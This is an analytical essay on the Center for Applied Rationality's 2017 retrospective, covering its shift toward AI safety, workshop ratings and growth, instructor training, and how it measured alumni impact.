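# The Center for Applied Rationality's 2017 retrospective

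## What was CFAR in 2017, and what is the retrospective?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. In 2017 its office was in Berkeley, California. That December it published a review of the past twelve months, the *CFAR 2017 Retrospective*, along with a report on what its former participants had gone on to do, an appeal for donations, and an update on its search for a building. The retrospective takes about five minutes to read, is written in the first person, and is mostly a chronology. The year's costs and achievements are covered only in the other three documents.

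### CFAR before 2017

By CFAR's account, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, though Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a "rationality minicamp" in May 2011 and incorporation papers that July under the name Feynman Foundation. The present name first appeared in a progress report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, which means getting very capable AI systems to preserve human values. Salamon had worked at MIRI since 2008, so at least one founder was interested in AI before CFAR existed. According to a *New York Times* article that the timeline quotes, she volunteered in 2011 to find out how to help people think more clearly about AI risk, a subject they tended to dismiss.

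CFAR's standard product was the "mainline" workshop, a residential course of four to five days for newcomers, averaging around 23 people. Most participants paid, and some came on scholarships. A reader commenting under CFAR's LessWrong copy of the retrospective put the price at $4,000.

The teaching consisted largely of named techniques. A CFAR speaker in EA Global's *CFAR workshop* (2018) described rationality as forming true beliefs and taking effective action, and listed these among the tools for it:

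- Double Crux: two people who disagree look for a claim on which both their views depend, so that settling it would move one of them.
- Goal Factoring: a person lists what some activity is for, then looks for better ways to get each of those things.
- Focusing: a person attends to a vague feeling about a problem until they find words that fit it.

CFAR also had Internal Double Crux, a version of Double Crux for one person whose own inclinations conflict. Executive director Pete Michaud wrote in CFAR's fourth-quarter newsletter for 2017 that a surprising amount of CFAR's impact had come from helping participants use the technique on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The staff planned to spend four days in January practicing Internal Double Crux on one another.

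CFAR had close ties to MIRI. A workshop alum wrote in the comments on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the two groups shared staff and office space. In 2015 and 2016, CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program at MIRI's request, and MIRI also used the program to find researchers. CFAR drew just as heavily on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EAs attended workshops and donated money, and a local EA group handled logistics for two workshops in Prague in 2017.

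### The turn to AI safety

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced a new mission for CFAR in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon 2016), posted on LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality. She argued that general artificial intelligence will be enormously important if anyone invents it, and that making it safe is a research problem on which nobody yet has opinions that others could copy and be right. She therefore thought there was a shortage of good collective thinking, more than of people willing to endorse AI safety. She concluded that an organization that teaches thinking should teach the fairly small number of people close to the problem, and should resist the temptation to recruit them to its own current views.

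She had three groups in mind: students, researchers and managers in AI and machine learning; people in effective altruism who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds in a field as confusing as this one. She called the approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of how far a forecaster's probabilities fall from what happens. (A commenter, Jonah Sinick, pointed out that better forecasters have lower Brier scores.)

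CFAR planned to change its schedule less than its mission. Salamon told a commenter that the general workshops would continue, with about as much development effort as before. She said this was because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget.

Many readers had wanted CFAR to stay "cause-neutral", teaching reasoning without ranking the problems people might apply it to. Some of them wanted this because they thought AI safety extremely important, and an open focus on it might put off participants who could otherwise have been persuaded. Nine days after the announcement, Salamon (2016) replied in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that CFAR would be neutral in some ways but not others. It would still give participants the information they themselves would want, even where its staff thought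 that information misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any view, and would avoid any method that would work less well if participants knew how it operated. But it would not spread its effort evenly over every use of rationality, because it was too small to do so without "horrible dilution", as a reader of the piece quoted her.

One donor, who expected to stop giving, argued that the new mission would damage the methods themselves. If CFAR's official position is that AI risk matters most, and its staff work and socialize almost entirely with people who agree, they will be tempted to discover and promote only ways of reasoning that lead to that conclusion. The donor also worried about a lack of feedback, because hardly anyone can tell whether a group is failing to reduce AI risk, whereas even a layperson can check the temperature to judge work on global warming. The donor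 did not object to a series of seminars for AI researchers, only to making them the whole mission.

Another reader doubted that general thinking skills would help much in AI safety, since knowledge of the field usually matters more. The alum who had mentioned the shared office was uncomfortable with the public image of AI safety, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Someone else suggested founding a second organization for the AI work and leaving CFAR as it was.

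On the other side, one commenter argued that people coordinate better when everyone in a group knows the others are committed to the same cause, which is hard to arrange in an organization that is officially neutral about causes. Another thought the main danger was to CFAR's reputation, and wrote in a discussion titled *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* that the same people could start again under a new name if the experiment went badly.

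These blog comments come from people who cared enough to write, so they can't show how CFAR's wider public felt. The donor's point about methods is still serious. It also applies to CFAR's measurements, because an organization that has decided AI risk is its priority will tend to score its alumni by what they do about AI risk.

The announcement also caused problems inside CFAR. In a footnote to the second post, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed", most notably with Valentine Smith and Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organization. Smith stayed, but Galef stepped down as president around the end of 2016 and went on to a project of her own. Salamon replaced her, and Michaud succeeded Salamon as executive director.

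### The four documents

Timelines Wiki dates all four documents to 16 December 2017. A copy of the retrospective went up on LessWrong on 19 December, and EA Forum (2017) lists a 20 December post by Salamon announcing the impact report and the fundraiser.

The retrospective is only loosely chronological. It opens with five introductory workshops from February to May, where newly trained volunteer instructors practiced, and a workshop in Seattle that those instructors ran on their own. It then covers an attempt to rebuild the curriculum, the first two "Tier II" workshops for alumni, and a meeting with MIRI researchers in November. The rest covers summer camps, a reunion, a short workshop before an EA conference, the AI Summer Fellows Program in September, three more standard workshops in October, and an open house. The retrospective doesn't include a budget. Its most important figures are in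 a short afternote, where Michaud gives 167 new alumni for 2016 and 275 for 2017.

The retrospective has little about AI, although CFAR had declared a focus on AI safety a year earlier. The September program gets one paragraph, in which the narrator reports being involved in only a few small parts of it and says it is too early to judge the results. The retrospective does not mention the Workshop on AI Safety Strategy (WAISS), for people who want to affect AI safety without doing technical research. It also omits AI Risk for Computer Scientists, the series that MIRI and CFAR later ran together, because that series began in February 2018.

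The *CFAR 2017 Impact Report*, by CFAR's research analyst, Dan Keys, is about measurement. It covers a survey of alumni and interviews with some of those whose work seemed most valuable. It also includes a sentence on CFAR's purpose that is halfway between the old mission and the new one. According to the report, the founding vision was to train people in rationality and have some of them work on the world's most important problems, and in 2016 CFAR decided to look especially at AI risk.

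Michaud signed the *CFAR 2017 Fundraiser*, which asks individual donors for $740,000 and sets out what the money would buy. His draft schedule for 2018, with two mainline workshops and seven WAISS, shows the new priorities far more plainly than the retrospective does. The last document, the *CFAR 2017 Venue Update*, concerns a house in Bodega Bay that CFAR hoped to buy. It also gives CFAR's income for 2017, about $1.5 million, and the almost $500,000 CFAR had spent on renting venues.

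### Who wrote the retrospective

Michaud wrote only the afternote, but a reader could easily take the whole text for his because CFAR's own copy has no byline at the top and only his name at the bottom. The main text refers to him in the third person, and its narrator lists the senior staff at the December open house as "me, Duncan Sabien, Pete Michaud, and Anna Salamon". Michaud's newsletter lists them as "myself, Anna, Duncan and Val", so by elimination the narrator is Val.

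In a second passage, the narrator and Salamon sit in on the Seattle workshop as participants because they are the only people at CFAR who have never taken the course, as one would expect of two founders. LessWrong's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, an index of posts about the organization, confirms the narrator's identity by listing Valentine as the author of the LessWrong copy.

The retrospective's judgments, such as "I found them fun" about the Tier II workshops, are those of one senior instructor who had helped found CFAR and who, by Salamon's account, had joined it to build something cause-neutral. That may be part of why the retrospective covers the general workshops at such length and AI so briefly, though his small part in the September program would also explain some of it.

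### The grant behind the reporting

CFAR's obvious reason to publish in December was to raise money. Another reason was probably a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder interested in both effective altruism and AI risk. In July 2016 Open Philanthropy had recommended giving CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Of this, $120,000 was for a summer program in Europe for mathematically gifted teenagers. The rest was for running workshops and for fixing problems in the organization by raising salaries, hiring someone for operations, using outside accountants, and having senior staff spend less time on sales.

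In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said its impression was that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", with only limited improvement over the previous two years. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals and thought CFAR had already brought talented people into work on AI risk and other EA causes. For example, it believed the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. But it also thought CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI, and after completing an evaluation of MIRI, it put a substantially lower value on the researchers CFAR had helped MIRI recruit.

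Renewal was to depend on milestones that CFAR had set for itself. By the end of 2017, CFAR had done work corresponding to most of them.

| Milestone in the 2016 grant | Counterpart by the end of 2017 |
|---|---|
| Published metrics of impact, especially alumni's changes of plan | Impact report |
| Quarterly updates to supporters | Newsletters, including the fourth-quarter one |
| Annual reviews and plans on the website | Retrospective and fundraiser post |
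| Open houses for donors | Open house in Berkeley in December |
| Better accounting and financial reports | Round figures in the fundraiser post and venue update |

The link between the two columns is an inference. In the four documents, CFAR never gave the grant as its reason for writing them, and some of the practices predate the grant. CFAR had posted a year-end case for donations in 2013, 2014 and 2015, and it began its first impact survey in May 2016, two months before the grant. The last row is also a weak match because a few round figures are much less than a financial report, though CFAR may have given its board more.

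Still, the list and the timing both fit closely. Timelines Wiki found no annual review for 2016, and the 2017 set appeared in the second year of a two-year grant. Michaud wrote in the fundraiser post that CFAR had applied for an institutional grant of at least $400,000, but did not name the funder. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1,000,000.

Individual donors also read the retrospective. On 25 December, Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) linked to it in *The Story CFAR*, along with the impact report and the plans for 2018. He called the chance to buy a permanent venue a reason to give now, and told readers to do their own research before deciding.

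## How did the workshops and the instructor training go?

### The workshop sprint

CFAR opened 2017 with a "sprint" of five mainline workshops between February and early May, more than it had run in any recent full year. It wanted to see whether it could sustain one or two workshops a month, and to give trainee instructors practice. In a July newsletter to alumni, CFAR (2017) reported an average rating of 9.19 for the sprint, against a historical average of 9.20, so the faster pace and the use of trainees hadn't made participants noticeably less happy.

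Attendance was weaker, with an average cohort of 23.3 people against 26.4 historically. In an April newsletter, CFAR (2017) explained that it had planned six workshops but cancelled the sixth because it could not fill it. The plan called for almost 200 seats in three months, when CFAR had historically filled about 170 in a whole year. That is about 33 seats per workshop, so CFAR was hoping to run larger workshops than usual as well as more of them. Michaud wrote that the shortfall was in outreach, which was "me, basically", and that the operations team could easily have handled a sixth workshop.

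So CFAR did reach a limit during the sprint, in recruitment rather than operations. Part of the trouble was staffing. In the same newsletter, Michaud advertised CFAR's one remaining vacancy, for someone to work out whom it most wanted at workshops and how to get them there. The limit also seems to have been more on how fast CFAR could fill workshops than on total demand. By July, a workshop planned for Prague in the fall had a waiting list, and CFAR needed only about ten more people for a second one there, which it went on to run. In December, CFAR was accepting only waitlist applications for its January workshop.

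In CFAR's retrospective, Smith described a sprint of five workshops, but Michaud told donors in a footnote to CFAR's fundraiser post that it had tried to run six in a row and filled only five. Someone who read only the retrospective would assume that five had always been the plan. Michaud called recruiting participants an "Actually Hard" problem, while the main text of the same post describes the lack of a permanent venue as CFAR's biggest bottleneck for special programs. A venue might well have saved staff time and money, but it wouldn't have filled the sixth workshop. To make recruiting easier, CFAR intended to run more free programs, which Michaud said were much easier to recruit for.

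### Twelve new instructors

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, had taken on building a system to keep producing qualified instructors over the long term. Training began in November 2016 with twelve alumni. Sabien led two training workshops for them early in 2017, and they practiced on real participants during the sprint. Michaud expected all twelve to be able to teach at least a couple of classes by early May, and some of them to handle as much work as an experienced instructor and get similar ratings.

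The test was a workshop in Seattle from 7 to 11 June. One of the trainees announced on LessWrong, in *CFAR workshop with new instructors in Seattle*, that it would be CFAR's first workshop in the city and would run without the core instructors. The trainees did everything themselves, including finding participants, designing the curriculum and handling logistics.

| | Historical average | Sprint | Seattle |
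|---|---|---|---|
| Participants per workshop | 26.4 | 23.3 | 18 |
| Overall rating | 9.20 | 9.19 | 9.33 |
| Rating of classes | 8.57 | not given | 8.22 |
| Rating of time with staff outside class | 9.14 | not given | 9.53 |

Michaud called Seattle "a huge success" for the training program. He also reported that the classes had scored almost one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below average, and the time with staff more than one above it. Both gaps are under 0.4 points, and individual participants would differ by more than that, so he was almost certainly describing the spread between workshop averages. Neither result is remarkable on that scale. If workshop averages follow a bell curve, about a third of them will be at least one standard deviation from the norm by chance. With 18 participants, the improvement in the overall rating is equivalent to two or three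 people each giving one more point.

The Seattle workshop suggests that the trainees could run an event people enjoyed about as much as usual, which mattered because CFAR wanted instructors who could work unsupervised. The class scores are less reassuring, but they are also weak evidence, and a first solo workshop is a hard test of anyone's teaching.

Michaud's ideal schedule for 2018 included another instructor training series, with four linked weekends and guided practice at workshops. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reports that 20 candidates had reached the second and final phase of that year's program. Some of them had taught alongside staff at a July workshop and tried out two new classes there.

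### What a rating of 9.2 can show

Participants in Seattle liked the classes less than usual but rated the workshop above average. Classes also have the lowest average of the three ratings over CFAR's history. Participants seem to have rated the whole experience, in which the people they spent time with mattered at least as much as the teaching.

CFAR had partly intended this. Salamon wrote in a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR that the organization had tuned its workshops to help people make friends, with small interactive classes, work in pairs, and flashcards for learning names and faces. Many participants had told her that a workshop was the first place they had managed to make friends in the decade or more since college. So a high rating may well reflect something valuable without reflecting any improvement in how people reason.

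Ratings are good for detecting an unhappy cohort or an unpopular class, but they are a poor measure of learning. A person can enjoy a class on planning without getting better at it, and someone who has paid several thousand dollars has a motive to believe the money was well spent. The scale presumably stops at ten, so an average of 9.2 also leaves little room for better teaching to raise the score.

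Early in 2017 Sabien began a more informative test. He asked people who had never attended a workshop to read CFAR's handbook and then fill out the same surveys as workshop participants. There were 24 of them by April, with more to come. CFAR hypothesized that the workshop experience was much more powerful than the written content alone, and a comparison with readers could have shown whether the residential format was worth its price. But the surveys still relied on self-reports, and unless people are assigned to the two groups at random, those who agree to read a handbook may differ in many ways from those who pay for a workshop. Michaud promised to tell alumni what CFAR found, but his July and December newsletters don't mention it, and neither does the retrospective.

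In CFAR's impact report, Keys acknowledged that he found it harder to estimate CFAR's part in a gain in skill than in a career change. His example was a September 2016 program for machine learning researchers, which CFAR had designed mainly to make them think more carefully about the effects of AI. A year later, CFAR still found it hard to tell how well that had worked.

### New material for alumni

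Shortly after Seattle, CFAR's staff and some of the new instructors spent about a week on a "curriculum reforging", asking what they would teach if they were building the curriculum from scratch. Smith described this as a response to an opportunity rather than a problem, because they had more good ideas than the mainline workshop could hold. In July Michaud had plenty of suggestions for changing the workshop's structure, but according to Smith, it had changed very little by December. This may be partly because ratings were steady, which gave nobody a strong reason to change it.

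Much of the new material went into the Tier II workshops, which CFAR ran in mid-July and early December. Until then, CFAR had reserved much of its material for staff and trainee instructors because it required too much time and background to teach to newcomers. Michaud, writing within days of the first Tier II workshop, called it a big success at passing on unusual skills.

The assessments in December were more modest. Smith wrote that Tier II was not yet as reliably coherent as the introductory workshop, and that CFAR was still working out how to set participants' expectations and then meet them. He thought people were getting some value from it, much as they had from CFAR's workshops in 2013, and expected it to become "something good with time". Michaud also found it less coherent than the mainline workshop, though some instructors had found it extremely helpful for trying out new classes.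 Neither man gave ratings for Tier II, so it can't be compared with the mainline workshops even on satisfaction, which is a weak measure.

In early August, Smith ran a lighter, three-day workshop for 14 people just before an EA conference. Several of them said afterward that it had helped to arrive already knowing someone. CFAR spent most of September on the AI Summer Fellows Program, then ran three more mainline workshops in October, two in Prague and one at its usual venue in California.

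### Five days with MIRI

In early November, a few MIRI researchers joined CFAR's staff for a five-day workshop. Smith wanted the workshop because both groups were trying to understand what rationality is and how it works in practice. CFAR studied how people make decisions and what they do with new techniques, while MIRI started from mathematical models of agents.

Sabien saw that several of CFAR's techniques addressed a problem within one person that was similar to a question on MIRI's research agenda. The question was how much to let an AI do when it knows more than the people who built it and disagrees with them about what to do. Always overruling the AI would waste what it knows, but always deferring to it would make everything depend on its having the right goals.

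Someone who resolves in January to go running every morning will know more by March, for example that running hurts their knee. But by then they would also like to stay in bed. When they make the resolution, they have to decide how tightly to bind themselves, given that they may later have a good reason to break it, or only an excuse.

The comparison is imperfect, because a person's later self usually shares most of the earlier self's aims, and a superintelligent AI might not. CFAR still found it useful enough to draw on for the December Tier II workshop. Smith had little sense of what MIRI had gained.

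### How much CFAR grew

In the afternote, Michaud wrote that the number of new alumni rose 61%, from 167 in 2016 to 275 in 2017. The increase was actually 65% (108 more people on a base of 167). The mistake probably came from dividing 167 by 275, which gives 61%. The error slightly understates CFAR's growth, and Michaud repeated it in the fundraiser post.

About 135 of the year's new alumni came from the sprint and the Seattle workshop, assuming nearly everyone there was a newcomer. Those workshops were smaller than the historical average, so CFAR was growing by running more workshops rather than filling them better. That fits what the cancellation of the sixth workshop had shown about recruitment.

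### Salamon's later account

Five years later, Salamon was much less satisfied with what CFAR had been teaching. Salamon (2022) wrote in *Comment reply* that CFAR had got less far than one might have hoped toward a "real art of rationality", one that helps people make progress on hard problems such as AI risk. Her main guess was that CFAR had run into the same trouble as many self-help movements, which is that producing something that looks like success is easier and more immediately rewarding than finding out what works.

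By her account, CFAR kept or dropped classes based on how convinced the staff were of them, how much students liked them, and whether students seemed to change in ways the staff approved of. Some of that evidence came from follow-ups months or years after a workshop. But CFAR did too little to check whether a class helped anyone make lasting progress on an outside problem. The 2017 figures fit this description, since CFAR could report participants' satisfaction to two decimal places but had almost no comparable data on whether their reasoning had improved.

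Salamon had once hoped that participants' own goals would provide the missing test. But many of them wanted to do well in their careers or improve at public speaking, where people can often feel they are succeeding because they have become better at influencing others or themselves. She had also hoped that caring about AI safety would serve as a check on the curriculum. But it takes too long to learn whether a technique has helped with AI safety, while CFAR could see fairly quickly whether participants were moving toward AI safety careers or coming to trust MIRI. She thought these quicker signals had shaped what she taught, even though she was trying not to persuade anyone.

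Her example was Internal Double Crux, which she had developed partly from the way mathematicians read a textbook, accepting a proof and then arguing with themselves until the theorem also feels true. She led many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk, and she featured the technique prominently in AI-focused programs largely because it seemed to persuade people to take the risk seriously. In hindsight she thought it had often helped people talk themselves into things. One man, whom she calls Bob, had burned out doing AI safety work. After a session with her he was no longer very worried about burning out, so he returned to the work, and he burned out again about a year later.

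In December 2017 Michaud had counted the technique's effect on participants as good news, and he and Salamon may well have been describing the same pattern. The departing donor warned about something similar, methods that lead people to CFAR's own conclusions.

Salamon called her post "personal guesswork". She wrote mainly about her own part and had not consulted most of her former colleagues. A handful of stories like Bob's also isn't enough to tell how often the technique did harm. One commenter thought CFAR had got quite far, and that finding out what works was even harder in AI safety than in rationality training. Salamon agreed that CFAR had done some real good. She listed people who met through CFAR and were glad of it, techniques such as Double Crux and Goal Factoring, and workshops that left people more reflective for at least four days and often, to a lesser extent, for several months.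 She also said that programs to help MIRI's research had sometimes provided the kind of test the rest of the curriculum lacked. For instance, a version of Focusing for researchers had become respected partly because it contributed to concrete progress.

In 2017, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of CFAR's retrospective also made the comparison with self-help, arguing that relying on workshop fees would push CFAR toward marketing and rich clients, as it does the self-help industry, and away from the people most worth teaching. Relying on donors turned out to create pressures too. Salamon wrote in 2025 that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways.

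By then she said she could no longer run the old workshops herself. She had been constantly frightened about AI risk, and had judged participants too much by whether they might do safety research, give money or spread CFAR's culture. Many instructors also had a very hard time between 2013 and 2020. When CFAR resumed workshops, it made all its teaching staff very part-time. Sabien, who had built the instructor training, strongly criticized CFAR in the comments on one of its posts.

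## How did CFAR measure its impact, and why did it favor AI-focused programs?

### The early AI programs

CFAR's first program for would-be AI safety researchers was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which ran for three weeks in July 2015. MIRI paid for it, and participants attended free. The program was a last-minute idea, and CFAR confirmed it only after enough good people had applied. The organizers said they couldn't have planned it a year earlier, because many mathematicians had only recently become willing to think about AI risk.

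The program soon helped MIRI hire an important researcher. In case studies from January 2017, CFAR (2017) described Scott Garrabrant, a graduate student choosing between a postdoc in mathematics and a job at MIRI. After MSFP he finished his PhD in five months and joined MIRI, where he led the work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, considered logical induction the group's most important result in five years. Garrabrant guessed that without the program he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc instead.

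CFAR ran MSFP again in 2016. That September it also held a workshop for machine learning researchers. Salamon later described it as a one-off experiment, with most of a standard CFAR workshop followed by a day of discussion about AI alignment. The Future of Life Institute paid for it, probably through a 2015 recommendation of $111,757 that Timelines Wiki lists as being for a workshop for promising AI students. CFAR's AI-focused programs also included the strategy workshop, WAISS.

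In 2017 MIRI no longer needed CFAR to run a summer program, but CFAR ran one anyway, called the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP). Smith explained in CFAR's retrospective that the staff wanted to get better at helping people work on AI risk, and that working with mathematicians and programmers kept giving them promising ideas. According to MIRI (2018), 50 people applied for 20 places, and the next year more than 170 applied for 30. According to the 2018 announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, the program would train fellows in CFAR's techniques, including advanced material from its alumni workshops, and in reasoning about the foundations of AI.

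### Counting changed paths

CFAR wanted to know what its alumni did for the world that they would not have done without CFAR. Keys sent them a survey in May 2016 and an updated version with more room for written answers in June 2017. Keys asked whether they were having more positive impact because of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently and how CFAR had contributed.

As Keys explained in CFAR's impact report, staff then read each person's answers and judged three things:

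1. Is the person's current path high-impact?
2. Is it substantially better than their old path?
3. Did CFAR play a significant role in the change?

CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact" (IEI). A path could qualify because of what the person was likely to do later, as long as they were already taking concrete steps. Donors met the first criterion if they had given $5,000 to effective charities or planned to give 5% of their income. They also had to have given at least $5,000 more than before, and at least $5,000 more than they would have without CFAR. Staff added a few people to the count after talking to them.

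Of CFAR's 894 alumni in June 2017, 159 qualified, or about 18%.

| Main kind of contribution | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations to EA organizations or causes | 32 |
| Steps toward a technical AI safety career, with no job in the field yet | 28 |
| Other EA work, or steps toward it | 27 |
| Work with EA or AI organizations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading EA, rationality or AI groups and events | 17 |
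| Work at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Work with CFAR or its summer camps | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

A simple count gives someone who donated $5,000 to a nonprofit the same weight as its founder. So Keys also rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10, using a scale from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism (EA) career-advice organization. Alumni who worked at MIRI or other EA and AI organizations had the highest average ratings, and donors were near the bottom.

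Keys found the ratings only a little more helpful than the count. He thought the largest impacts were more than a hundred times the smallest, a wider range than the scale allows. He wrote that on a scale with no upper limit, it would be hard to say whether someone deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200, and the choice would greatly affect the total.

### Where the 3.3 came from

Keys then compared the average rating of people who had attended AI-focused programs with that of people who had attended mainline workshops. Many alumni had attended both, and he could not easily tell which program had made the difference, so he did the calculation twice.

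In the first version, CFAR gave every program a person had attended full credit for that person's rating. For example, if an alum rated 6 had attended a mainline workshop and later MSFP, the 6 counted toward both programs' averages. By this method, the average increase in impact was 3.7 times as large for participants in AI-focused programs as for participants in mainline workshops.

In the second version, only a person's first program got credit, so the same alum's 6 would count only toward the mainline workshop. This version gave a ratio of 2.9. Keys averaged the two ratios to get 3.3.

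The first method can give an AI program credit for what an earlier workshop did, while the second can do the reverse. Using both was a sensible way to check how much the result depended on how the credit was divided, and the difference was fairly small. But the range from 2.9 to 3.7 covers only that source of uncertainty. Only about a ninth of CFAR's programs had an AI safety focus, so a few highly rated people could have moved the average a lot, and Keys gave no margin of error.

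The ratio is also per participant and does not adjust for program length. MSFP lasted about four times as long as a mainline workshop, so a ratio of about four would only have made the two equal per day. The machine learning workshop was much shorter, and Keys did not give separate figures for each program.

Still, the result fit what CFAR already believed, and Michaud used it in his plans for 2018. In a comment under the retrospective, Salamon told donors that the good CFAR did seemed almost proportional to the number of free programs it could run, because it could aim those at important work on AI. Another commenter thought it strange to cut back on workshops that people would pay $4,000 to attend. He expected most of the value of teaching rationality widely to come years later, as it does for a startup. A survey of what alumni are doing now would largely miss that later value.

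### The interviews

In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It chose mainly people whose work was relevant to existential risk and whose path CFAR had plausibly affected, and it left out those whose impact came mostly from working at CFAR.

Two of the 29 people did not reply or did not want a profile. CFAR concluded that it had not much affected the paths of another five, almost a fifth of the remaining 27, even though the group was selected partly because CFAR seemed to have made a difference. Closer examination might have ruled out some of the 159 IEIs too.

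The interviewers asked each alum what "counterfactual you", who had never met CFAR, would be doing. Keys thought this wording would reduce flattery, since the natural polite answer is that this other self would be doing well too. The interviewers also asked about other influences. Staff wrote up each interview as a profile of about two pages and sent it to the alum to check.

To judge someone's impact, staff asked how hard the person would be to replace and how large a donation their employer would accept in exchange for losing them. They also tried to estimate what percentage of the responsibility was CFAR's. They judged that 13 of the 22 people profiled had an increase in expected impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an EA organization. They were more confident about CFAR's role than about the value of each person's work.

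Twelve of the 22 were included for AI safety work and ten for work in the EA community. Twelve of the 22 were included mainly for what CFAR expected them to do in the future, though some already had substantial achievements. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal details and the kind of judgments a hiring committee makes. Keys acknowledged that outsiders therefore couldn't check the figure of 13.

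The January case studies, which CFAR did publish, give some idea of what a change of path could look like. The researcher Jessica Taylor decided to join MIRI at a workshop in 2015. She thought she would probably have ended up there anyway, and put the chance that she would not have at 10% to 50%. Patrick LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to 60%, but did not expect the estimate to be very accurate. In Taylor's case, as in Garrabrant's, much of the expected benefit was in getting someone to MIRI sooner, which is worth something but much less than the person's whole career.

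### How much of the ratio is selection?

All 12 profiled alumni who worked directly on AI safety knew about the subject before they came to CFAR. It was already a major focus for eight of them, and some had done research with MIRI. CFAR had also recognized most of the 22 profiled alumni as especially promising when they first arrived. People like this were the natural candidates for AI-focused programs, and many of them would probably have done well in AI safety without one.

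Keys's data give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Among alumni who had been involved in the EA or rationality community before CFAR, 32% had an IEI, against 14% of the others. Even if everyone in the AI programs had come from that community and nobody in the mainline workshops had, this difference alone would produce a ratio of only about 2.3, so it can't explain all of the 3.3. But community involvement is a crude measure. CFAR could also select for mathematical ability and an existing wish to work on AI safety, which should predict a career in the field much better.

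There is some evidence that the programs themselves had an effect. For four of the nine people doing technical safety work, an AI-focused program had been the most influential part of their involvement with CFAR, a large share given how few such programs there had been. A better test would be to follow the applicants CFAR turned away, including about 30 from AISFP in 2017. Comparing those who just missed a place with those who just got one would remove much of the difference in ability and interest between the groups.

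The 3.3 rating also depends on how valuable MIRI's research was, because MSFP existed partly to find researchers for MIRI, and Keys's scale gave people who worked with MIRI some of the highest scores. A survey of alumni can't determine that value. Open Philanthropy had already lowered its estimate of the value of the researchers CFAR helped MIRI recruit. The count of 159 has a similar problem, because 28 of those alumni qualified mainly through work with MIRI, CFAR or CFAR's summer camps.

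About half of all alumni did not answer the survey. Roughly a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, and CFAR counted them as having no IEI. The true number could therefore be above 159. The missing information could also distort the comparison between programs, since staff probably knew more about alumni who had gone to work at MIRI, in the same office, than about those who had attended one workshop and gone home.

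The June survey also came three months before AISFP, so its 3.3 figure doesn't cover that program, which was the first summer program CFAR ran without a request from MIRI.

### Criticism of the measure

Keys acknowledged many of the method's weaknesses. He warned that CFAR might overrate alumni whose impact was still to come and underrate those whose worldview differed from its own. He noted that people who volunteered for CFAR or moved to the Bay Area were more likely to have an IEI, but that enthusiasm might explain both. He also said that by interviewing only successful alumni, CFAR would tend to miss anyone it had drawn away from better work. The method could also understate CFAR's impact, because it left out any benefit to people who never attended but picked up CFAR's ideas from the community around it.

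A reader of the LessWrong copy of CFAR's retrospective pointed out that this list left out the notorious unreliability of self-reports, and suspected that CFAR was putting too much weight on the numbers. The interviews partly addressed this objection, because staff could ask alumni to describe particular conversations or uses of a technique. But an alum can describe a workshop accurately and still be wrong about what would have happened without it.

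Mowshowitz raised a different worry in the Christmas post where he announced he was giving CFAR $4,000. All but eight of the 159 alumni had qualified through EA, rationality or AI safety activities. If CFAR judged itself by that number, its workshops might gradually become a way of selling those causes, when they were supposed to make people more effective and let them reach their own conclusions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it.

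He thought the remedy was to keep instructors focused on their students and far from the impact measurements, and he had been "assured this is the case". He had no better measure to offer, and he thought selling workshops to the public would distort CFAR's work even more.

The assurance is hard to reconcile with the impact report, in which Keys wrote that CFAR was already using the results to decide what participants to look for, which techniques to develop and which skills to emphasize in staff training. Even instructors who never saw an alum's score might have taught a curriculum that the scores had helped shape. Salamon later thought that such signals had shaped her own teaching, which suggests that Mowshowitz was right to worry.

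### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop. MIRI had announced plans to hire about ten researchers in two years, and its new projects needed programmers as well as mathematicians. A former CFAR staff member recalled that AIRCS began as a fairly independent project of a few colleagues and later became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

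The workshops lasted four or five days and had around 15 participants, compared with 23 at the 2016 machine learning workshop. The smaller size left more room for one-on-one conversation. On its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page, MIRI offered free flights from anywhere in the world and free housing at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay. MIRI covered the direct costs and lent some of its researchers. It ran eight workshops in 2018, according to its *2018 in review* (2019), and eight more in 2019, with ten planned for 2020 (MIRI 2019).

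About half the curriculum was rationality training, and the rest covered AI alignment and how soon powerful AI might arrive. CFAR (2019) estimated in its December 2019 progress report that its share of the work took about a third of its staff time. The summer program also continued. By 2019 it was using its old name again, and 31 people attended that year. The two programs together made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019.

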